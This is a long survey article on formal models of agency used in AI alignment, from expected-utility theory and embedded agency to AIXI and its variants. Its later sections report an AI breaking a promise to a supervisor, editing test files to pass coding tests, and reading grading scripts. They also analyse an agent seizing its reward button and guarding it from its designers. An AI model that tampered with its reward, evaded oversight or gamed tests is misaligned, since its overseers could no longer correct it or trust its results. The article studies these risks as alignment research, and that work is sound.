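# Formal theories of learning, information and optimisation as models of agency for AI alignment

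## What a formal model of an agent has to specify

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and whose behaviour theorists model as the pursuit of a goal. A thermostat fits this description loosely, a chess program fits it better, and a person fits it better still. Formal theories of agency specify mathematically what an agent believes, what it wants, and how its beliefs and wants produce its actions. Some also explain how training or natural selection could have produced such a system. These theories come from algorithmic information theory (which measures the complexity of data by the length of the programs that generate it), learning theory, control and optimisation theory, and thermodynamics.

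AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what their designers intend, draws on these theories because its main problems concern the systems' goals and beliefs. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone, which can carry a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. A drone with a harmless goal can still cause harm if its beliefs are wrong. If its map marks a highway as the customer's address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. Checking a system for either fault requires definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure the system against.

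### The standard model

The model starts with a finite set of actions the agent can take and a finite set of observations it can receive. Agent and environment take turns, and the history $h$ records all actions and observations so far. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each next action $a$ after history $h$. An environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which uses the word "agent" for the policy itself, notes that these definitions are symmetric, since swapping the two sets turns every policy into an environment and vice versa. Because the exchange of signals doesn't distinguish the agent from the environment, the model must also specify the agent's beliefs and goal.

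In Levine's version the world is in a hidden state $z_t$ at each step $t$. The agent's world model has two parts: $p$, which says how likely each starting state is and which states produce which observations, and a transition rule $T$, which says how actions change the state. The agent's belief $q_t$ is a probability distribution over hidden states. To update it, the agent first pushes the old belief through the transition rule, then applies Bayes's rule to the new observation $x_t$:

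$$\bar q_t(z)=\sum_{z'}T(z\mid z',a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z'),\qquad q_t(z)\propto p(x_t\mid z)\,\bar q_t(z).$$

(The sign $\propto$ means "rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1".) The goal enters as a utility function $u(\tau)$, a number for each complete run $\tau$ of states, observations and actions. World model and policy together assign every run a probability $Q_\pi(\tau)$, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

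$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)].$$

The expectation is the agent's own. The real world may not obey the world model at all, as with the drone's map.

Levine also describes an agent that must choose between two treatments, where a hidden variable decides which one works. With some numbers added, this shows the whole machine running. Suppose a patient has strain A or strain B, each with probability 0.5, and a test names the right strain 80% of the time. A cure has utility 1, anything else 0, and each treatment cures only its own strain. If the test reads A, Bayes's rule gives $0.5\times0.8/(0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2)=0.8$ for strain A. Treatment A then has expected utility 0.8 and treatment B 0.2, so the agent gives treatment A. A second, independent test would add nothing. If it agreed with the first, the belief would rise to 0.94; if it disagreed, the belief would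 fall back to 0.5; and the average chance of a cure would stay at 0.8. An expected-utility maximiser would pay nothing for that test, because it values information only for the decisions the information improves. (Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, gives information a value of its own.)

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does and does not guarantee

Why suppose that an agent maximises the expectation of anything? The classic answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, counting indifference as a comparison. Transitivity requires that an agent which likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N. Continuity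 rules out abrupt reversals of preference under tiny changes in probability. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Preferences satisfy all four if and only if some function $u$ on outcomes exists such that

$$L\succeq M\iff\sum_\omega L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_\omega M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

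where $L\succeq M$ means that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If death has utility 0 and a full cure utility 1, and the agent is indifferent between a certain partial recovery and a 70% chance of the cure (with death otherwise), then partial recovery has utility 0.7. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states the theorem for distributions over histories, which is the form that fits an agent acting over time.

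The theorem does not show that any real system satisfies the axioms, or that violating them would harm a system. Showing harm requires a further argument, usually a money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each trade around the cycle and end up with what it started with, but less money. Many writers on AI risk concluded that a sufficiently capable AI must behave as an expected-utility maximiser, since otherwise others could exploit it.

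Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that this inference fails at the completeness axiom. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. This is a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the extra dollar to the album. In the standard money pump against an agent with such a gap, the agent swaps the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Its preferences permit each swap, but together the swaps lose it a dollar. However, its preferences never require it to make the second swap. It can follow the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I have already turned down". Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against a preference if its strict preferences are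 transitive, it knows the coming offers and it can reason backwards from them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book also gives money pumps for the other three axioms, but they assume completeness, so they do not apply to this agent.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) claims only that a system that is already a little goal-directed is under some pressure towards coherence. That claim survives the criticism and seems right, but it is much weaker than a theorem.

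Even if every advanced system obeyed the axioms, saying that a system maximises expected utility would predict nothing about its behaviour without some restriction on the utility function. Any sequence of actions maximises expected utility under a function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this holds even for a system that does nothing. The paper also argues that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable procedure produces choices that comply with the axioms.

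In experiments, language models' choices have been only partly consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between financial assets. The models ranked the assets with almost perfect consistency, but adding a plainly inferior third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found less consistency in moral choices. It tested five models on twelve sets of dilemmas each, and no model was transitive on all twelve. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking of principles.

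Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings influence behaviour outside the questionnaire. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held back from the fit. Then they told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The models could write better when prompted to, since work written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. So a utility function can accurately describe a system's choices in one setting without predicting its effort in another.

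Some researchers propose designing agents that violate the axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe assistant needs both preferential gaps and lexicographic utilities, in which no amount of a lower-ranked good outweighs a higher-ranked one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly proposes that an agent with complete preferences within each task, but preferential gaps between schedules of tasks, would have no reason to manipulate its users into setting easier tasks.

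### Measuring loss and information

Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the return a policy achieves. In the treatment example, the best policy follows the test and cures 80% of patients. A policy that always gives treatment A cures 50%, so its regret is 0.3.

The information measures all derive from surprise, $-\log_2 s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the probability an observer gave to $x$ before seeing it.

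- **Entropy** is average surprise, $H=-\sum_x r(x)\log_2 r(x)$. The strain of an untested patient has an entropy of 1 bit; after one test, with the odds at 80 to 20, it has 0.72 bits.
- **Mutual information** is the entropy that knowing one variable removes, on average, from another. The test and the strain share $1-0.72=0.28$ bits.
- **KL divergence** (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average extra surprise from believing $s$ when $r$ is correct, $\mathrm{KL}(r\Vert s)=\sum_x r(x)\log_2\frac{r(x)}{s(x)}$. Believing 80 to 20 when the truth is 50 to 50 costs 0.32 bits per case. The reverse mistake costs 0.28, so the measure is not symmetric.

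Information can have no utility. The second test provides 0.18 bits about the strain but has no value to the doctor. KL divergence also describes how developers first train a language model. They adjust the model to lower its average surprisal on human text. This average equals the KL divergence between human text and the model's predictions, plus the entropy of human text, which no model can reduce.

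Most guarantees of low regret assume realisability, meaning that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60%, and the coin is in fact fair. The evidence then follows a random walk, and the learner swings forever between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Its predictions still have bounded error relative to its hypotheses. If a Bayesian learner gives a hypothesis a prior weight of 1/8, its predictions will be worse than that hypothesis's by at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits in total, whatever the truth is. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that this guarantee covers only predictions. Without realisability, estimates of hidden causes can be badly wrong, and the existing proofs that a universal learner *acts* well no longer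 apply. The corresponding condition in game theory, called a "grain of truth", is that each player's prior gives some weight to how the other players really behave. This is harder to satisfy because the players are modelling one another.

### Agents that are part of the world they model

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold every possible game in his head, and acts only through the controller. The standard model describes agents like him, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment. Emmy lives in the real world. She is smaller than her environment, is made of the same stuff, and can alter herself. Embedded agents like her face four interrelated problems.

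**Decision theory.** The standard model compares what would happen under each action, but an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which action it will take. It is then unclear what would happen under the others. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and its only goal is money. It searches for proofs, and takes the $5 if it can prove the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If a proof exists, the program finds it and takes the $5. The first half of the sentence is then true, and so is the second, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. The program's own logic can therefore prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and the program takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

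**Embedded world models.** A complete model of the world would contain the agent, and hence the model itself. Sometimes no accurate model can exist. For example, if road builders read a map of their unfinished road and then deliberately build something different, any map they are given will be wrong. Even an agent that knew the exact laws of physics could compute only a few of their consequences, but ordinary Bayesian reasoning assumes that an agent already knows everything its beliefs imply.

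**Robust delegation.** An agent that learns or builds a successor hands its goals to something more capable than itself, whose individual steps it cannot predict. Trust is hard to formalise here. An agent that trusts its later self because it trusts its own reasoning becomes inconsistent, again by Löb's theorem. An agent that trusts without grounds may put off a task forever because it expects some later self to do it. The first agent also cannot simply install a reward button, because a capable successor has reason to seize it.

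**Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. For example, an agent building a house should not create a helper whose only goal is to build stairs. The harder case arises by accident, when a search through a rich space of programs finds one that is itself optimising for something.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that concepts which fail in a case as simple as choosing between two banknotes are a poor basis for reasoning about powerful machines. They say the example is not a forecast of how real systems will fail. One can accept their argument and still doubt that engineers must wait for answers to these foundational questions.

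### Goals that training did not intend

Subsystem alignment has a counterpart in ordinary machine learning. Training searches for a policy that scores well on a reward, but the policy it finds may pursue a goal of its own. Inner alignment is the match between the training objective and that goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the match fails but the system stays competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one, an agent learned a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but ignored the coin and ran to the end. The designers had stated the goal correctly, so this was not what *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls misspecification. "Reach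 the coin" and "reach the end" both belonged to what *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the training-compatible goal set, the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in every situation it met in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with an "anti-expert", it followed that one just as faithfully while collecting negative rewards.

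Better training data can help reduce goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) pits the learner against an adversary that picks the training levels on which the learner's regret is highest. A learner that pursues a proxy does badly on levels where the proxy and the true goal diverge, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. In a maze game where the two goals diverged in only 1% of levels, every regret-based method tested learned the intended goal. This approach works only if someone can supply levels in which the goals diverge, which is easy for coins and mazes but much harder for a goal like honesty.

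The standard model thus leaves many questions open, and the formal theories of agency address five of them. What would an ideal learner do, with unlimited computation or with very little? What must an agent know about the world if it succeeds across many tasks? What happens to the thing we care about when a strong optimiser maximises a proxy for it? Which of the policies that fit the training data does training select? What limits do the laws of physics place on the energy used and heat released by any system that learns and acts?

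## AIXI: an ideal agent built from algorithmic information theory

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, which can learn any environment that a computer program can describe. Marcus Hutter published it in 2000. It combines the standard model's expected-utility maximiser with a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff's method specifies what an agent should believe before it has seen anything, which the standard model leaves open. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it. Alignment researchers study it to work out what a supremely capable agent would do if it pursued only a reward signal.

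### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The construction starts from a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program written for any other computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ output it:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. Switching to another universal computer changes these values by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one computer simulate the other. No algorithm computes $K$, since finding the shortest program would require determining which programs eventually finish.

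Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. Feed $U$ a stream of coin flips as its program, and take the probability of $x$ to be the chance that the output begins with $x$. The flips spell out any particular $n$-bit program with probability $2^{-n}$, so strings with short programs receive most of the probability. Up to a constant factor, this universal prior equals a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses $\nu$ that programs can express:

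$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under hypothesis $\nu$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$.

Suppose a 3-bit program describes a fair coin, a 6-bit program describes a source that always produces 1, and no other hypothesis matters. The prior weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the odds are 8 to 1 for the coin. Each observed 1 halves those odds, because the coin had only a 50% chance of producing it.

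| 1s seen so far | Odds, coin to "always 1" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 to 128 | 0.996 |

A single 0 would eliminate "always 1" for good.

The limit on a Bayesian learner's extra surprise applies to this mixture too, with $2^{-K(\nu)}$ as the prior weight. Since $\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\nu(x)$, taking logarithms gives

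$$-\log_2\xi(x)-\bigl(-\log_2\nu(x)\bigr)\le K(\nu).$$

If the source really does produce only 1s, the mixture's total surprise therefore stays below 6 bits for ever. Solomonoff's own bound concerns the case where some computable $\mu$ generates the data:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Bigl[\bigl(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}K(\mu).$$

For the 3-bit coin, the squared errors over infinitely many predictions add up to at most about 1, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

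This generality requires incomputability, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short form of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

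Some programs print a few bits and then run for ever without printing any more, and no algorithm can identify them all. The mixture therefore has to include them, so its probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure.

### From prediction to action

AIXI applies the universal prior to environments that respond to actions. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, build the agent in three steps, which in slightly simplified notation are

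$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\Vert\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\Vert\,a_{1:t}),$$

$$V^\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\sum_{h_t} r_t\,\xi^\pi(h_t),\qquad \pi^{\text{AIXI}}\in\arg\max_\pi V^\pi.$$

In the first line, $\nu(e_{1:t}\Vert a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The factor $2^{-K(\nu)}$ gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and the weighted sum over all environments is AIXI's world model. In the second line, $\xi^\pi(h_t)$ is the probability of the history $h_t$ when policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. $V^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward, which is finite because the discount factors $\gamma_t$ have a finite sum. AIXI follows a policy that maximises $V^\pi$. It needs no separate learning rule, because conditioning $\xi$ on the history reweights the environments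 by Bayes's rule.

The coin example becomes a decision problem if the agent must choose, before each bit, between a safe reward of 3 and a bet that pays 4 if the bit is 1 and nothing otherwise. The bet's expected reward is four times the probability of a 1, which is 2.2 at the start, exactly 3 after three 1s, and 3.3 after four. AIXI therefore takes the safe reward at first, is indifferent after the third 1, and bets after the fourth.

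AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can describe, but AIXI itself is not computable. AIXI therefore cannot model a world that contains itself, which is a problem when theorists treat it as part of its environment.

### Why AIXI would take over its reward channel

AIXI receives its reward from the environment as part of each percept, so it has to learn what produces the reward. Suppose its designers press a button whenever a room is clean. "Clean rooms produce reward" and "button presses produce reward" both fit every percept. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that, given a few assumptions, an advanced agent will face this ambiguity about its goal. The agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

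The agent can test the button hypothesis by pressing the button in a dirty room. Suppose that cleaning earns 0.9 per step, that the agent gives the button hypothesis a probability of 10%, and that it cares about the next 1,000 steps. If the hypothesis is false, the agent loses one step's reward by trying, an expected loss of about 0.8. If it is true, the agent can earn 1 per step from then on, an expected gain of about 10. The trial is therefore worth making, and after a success the agent has reason to guard the button against anyone who might take it away, including its designers. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. My numbers would not apply if the trial were irreversible, or if the designers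 could detect and punish it, so the argument is strongest for agents that can experiment safely.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a variant of AIXI without this incentive. It learns partly from a human mentor, whom it consults less and less, and eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. Under a formal assumption that the researchers examine empirically, its world model comes to reflect that intervening in the outside world does not affect its reward.

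Another response is to drop the reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history nearly fixes the utility of the whole. They prove that a best policy then exists, though it may not without continuity. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. The drive to control a reward channel therefore comes from AIXI's usual goal, and a universal learner could have a different one. A similar danger remains because the new utility still depends on what the agent sees and does. An agent that values the sight of a clean room on its camera has a reason to tamper with the camera.

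### Malign hypotheses and missing probability

The universal prior contains every computable hypothesis, including harmful ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the best-known case in 2016. A short program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants work out that someone is using the universal prior to make decisions. They could make their universe output correct predictions until a decision that matters to them, and then a false one. Researchers disagree about whether such programs would carry much weight, since the programs need bits to locate the right data to predict.

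Bad hypotheses are harder to correct when an agent acts as well as predicts. In the betting example, one hypothesis might be that anyone who bets will receive zero reward forever after. If this hypothesis has enough prior weight, AIXI never bets, and so never gets the evidence that would refute it. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any computable policy whose expected reward stays above some small threshold, a universal computer can be chosen that makes AIXI follow that policy for the same reason. Solomonoff's bound doesn't prevent this, because it covers only predictions about the history that actually occurs.

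The probability missing from a semimeasure also affects what AIXI does. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret it as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no further percept takes no further action. They prove that, for a reward maximiser, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. With discount factors of $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. Subtracting 2 from every reward would change nothing in ordinary decision theory, but here the values become −1 and 0, and the agent prefers the action that may kill it. Martin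 and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment tries to avoid death when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it when they lie between −1 and 0.

They also show that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, regardless of the real danger, because each step it survives is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted its death. It may still expect to die if it departs from its usual behaviour.

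Sterkenburg doubts the interpretation, because if the end of the world matters, one can encode it as a symbol in the data. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for it either. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and valuing each policy as if the gap were filled in the worst possible way. In the example, the worst case is receiving the lowest possible reward forever. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3 before the subtraction, compared with 1 for the alternative, and −2/3 after it, compared with −1, so the subtraction no longer changes the choice. They add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

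### Which computer sets the prior?

The most serious objection to the theory is that it does not specify which universal computer $U$ to use. Suppose another computer needs 6 bits for the fair coin and 3 for "always 1". The prior odds are now 8 to 1 against the coin, and after three 1s they rise to 64 to 1. The two computers' complexities differ only by a constant, but Sterkenburg points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large for any given sequence.

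This matters for claims that Solomonoff's theory explains why deep learning works. Chris Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that neural networks with random weights tend to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly, and suggested a link with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts the finding but not the link. Any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some universal computer, so we learn nothing about neural networks from the fact that they approximate it. Any such approximation also lacks the one property that recommended the ideal, the ability to learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg thinks researchers should instead find out which assumptions are built into a particular network and which data they suit.

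Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, reply that every learner needs some such assumptions and that experience cannot supply them all. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the $19^{16}$ functions that fit, equally many send 0 to each of the 19 possible values. Most people guess that 0 goes to 0, but past success with simple functions cannot justify the guess, because expecting simplicity to keep working is itself a prediction from past data.

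They propose favouring accessible predictors over simple ones. They give the universal computer a second tape $q$, which holds everything the learner has access to, such as software, datasets and a copy of the web. A program is then short if it can find what it needs on $q$. Someone who prefers a different computer can put a description of it on the tape. The information on the tape must also be easy to find, because in a library of all possible books, the directions to a particular book would be as long as the book.

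Let $M^q$ be the universal predictor with access to $q$, let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$, and let $L$ be total surprise on the data $x$. The regret theorem states that

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c,$$

where $M^{p,q}$ has access to both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on $U$. The fraction measures how much access to the rival's code would help someone who already has $q$ to predict the data. The proof is short. A universal predictor with access to $p$ can run $\mu_p$, so it does at least as well as $\mu_p$ up to a constant, and access to $q$ as well costs it at most another constant. If a rival's code contains the results of 1,000 evenly matched games that have not yet been played, it can beat $M^q$ by 1,000 bits, and the right-hand side is about 1,000 bits too. A rival can win by a wide margin only if its code already contains information about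 the answers.

This largely answers the objection that the choice of computer is arbitrary, at least for a learner whose background knowledge is much larger than the constant $c$. The theorem shows that no realistic rival will predict much better than $M^q$, but not that $M^q$ will predict well. It also doesn't explain deep learning, because it assumes unlimited computation. For real networks, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that functions a narrow network could compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. They say it is not yet known whether this bias extends to all short programs, or what it means for practical training methods. Singular learning theory approaches the same question through the geometry of the loss. Sterkenburg is right that universal induction does not yet explain neural networks, but for now it is a standard to compare them against.

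### Whether trained systems pursue reward

AIXI's goal is written into its definition, whereas a neural network's goal is whatever training happens to produce. One critic of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay on the theory's uses, therefore says the theory does not account for inner alignment. Researchers at AIXI Labs, a safety organisation founded in 2026 to study AI risks through variants of AIXI, have answered this and similar objections.

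The essay replies that AIXI can display something very like goal misgeneralisation. If a malign hypothesis gives it a false and persistent belief about how rewards arise, it will competently pursue the wrong thing, even though its goal is still to maximise reward. The essay also argues that highly capable systems are unlikely to drift away from reward, because they are rewarded in training across a huge range of tasks, and a change of date or president that could break their goal should break their abilities too. The coin-seeking agent of Langosco and colleagues is a counterexample to that last step, since moving the coin broke its goal and left its skills intact. That agent was trained on a single game, so the argument may hold better for broadly trained systems, but nobody has shown that it does.

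A related objection is that developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want, whereas AIXI treats reward itself as the goal, so it unsurprisingly ignores the intended meaning. Developers currently limit the damage by training on fairly short episodes and protecting the reward channel well. The founders of AIXI Labs expect agents that learn continually over long periods to converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but concede that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. The essay notes that developers want models to keep learning while they work on longer tasks, and may well show them their rewards along the way. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument also applies to an agent that does treat reward as a signal, because the agent still has to work out what the signal refers to. But such an agent may have other evidence about this. People learn what others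 want through fallible senses without concluding that only the sensations matter, and a model trained on human writing could do the same.

Experiments can test part of this dispute. Developers usually want the same behaviour that the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's outputs) rewards, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model is following. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, written as though OpenAI's grader rewarded one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the two styles swapped. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how strongly the model favours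 what the grader rewards over what leadership wants.

The team put the preferences in training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may suspect a test. The documents never describe how AI systems behave, so the models had no such behaviour to imitate. The team added the opposing preference because, in early trials without one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. To check the method, the team trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. The measure mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader.

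The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files also followed the grader more closely. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage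 points.

These results count against the view that reward only instils habits. The late checkpoint behaved much as the essay's reply describes, with a fairly stable aim and actions that followed its beliefs about where reward comes from. But the o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the rise was weaker on some of them. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least as plausible. Siding with a grader about quotation marks, or even about a broken promise, is also much less extreme than seizing control of it. The closest the o3 checkpoints came to that was looking for the grading script and reading it, which they did in up to a third of runs on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking.

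## Universal agents placed inside their environment

Critics call AIXI dualistic, after the philosophical view that the mind stands outside the physical world. Its mixture contains only environments that take actions as input and return percepts, and nothing in such an environment can alter the rule AIXI uses to pick its actions. Because AIXI is uncomputable, the mixture also leaves out every world that contains AIXI itself or a rival AIXI, so the guarantees on its predictions do not apply in those worlds.

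### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI runs on a computer under a hanging anvil, and one of its actions cuts the rope. A person in that position would expect the falling anvil to end their thinking. AIXI can expect only that its percepts will stop, because no hypothesis in its mixture describes an anvil that damages its ability to choose. For a reward maximiser, the end of percepts is equivalent to a reward of 0 for ever. If AIXI has learned that cutting the rope would stop its percepts, and its usual rewards are positive, it will leave the rope alone.

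AIXI can plan for damage to a robot it controls, but not for damage to its own computation. If a light blow would cross the wires to the robot's wheels, so that "left" turned it right, AIXI could foresee this and plan to steer the other way. If the blow would instead corrupt the chip that runs AIXI, AIXI would still assume, as it does in all its plans, that it will make the best possible choices afterwards. Its designers could teach it that anvils bring low reward by penalising it for going near them, but it might not apply that lesson to acid or a power cut.

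### Predicting actions and percepts together

Some theories, such as infra-Bayesian physicalism, replace AIXI's framework altogether. A more direct repair is to let each hypothesis explain the actions as well as the percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails, without proving it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what does go wrong. They apply the universal prior $\xi$ to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ and predict each percept from everything before it:

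$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h\,a_t)\,\nu(e_t\mid h\,a_t),\qquad w_\nu(h\,a_t)=\frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h\,a_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}.$$

Their agent, joint AIXI, maximises expected reward under these predictions. The weight $w_\nu$ depends on how well $\nu$ predicted the agent's actions, so each action is evidence about the world. For example, the agent might start with two equally likely hypotheses about a button. In the first, the button gives a reward and the agent presses it with probability 0.9, while in the second, it gives no reward and the agent presses it with probability 0.1. Once the agent presses the button, the odds that it gives a reward are 9 to 1 before any percept arrives, whereas AIXI would have left them at 1 to 1.

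The failure that Wyeth and Hutter prove occurs in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept copies the action just taken. AIXI's own mixture learns this whatever the actions are. The joint mixture may not, which follows from a theorem on "selected bits" that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published in 2011. They studied sequences that follow a simple rule only in places, such as unpredictable images with simple labels. They found a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, yet the universal prior's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1. If the first bit of each pair is an action and the second a percept, there are actions for which joint AIXI's total surprise at the percepts grows without limit.

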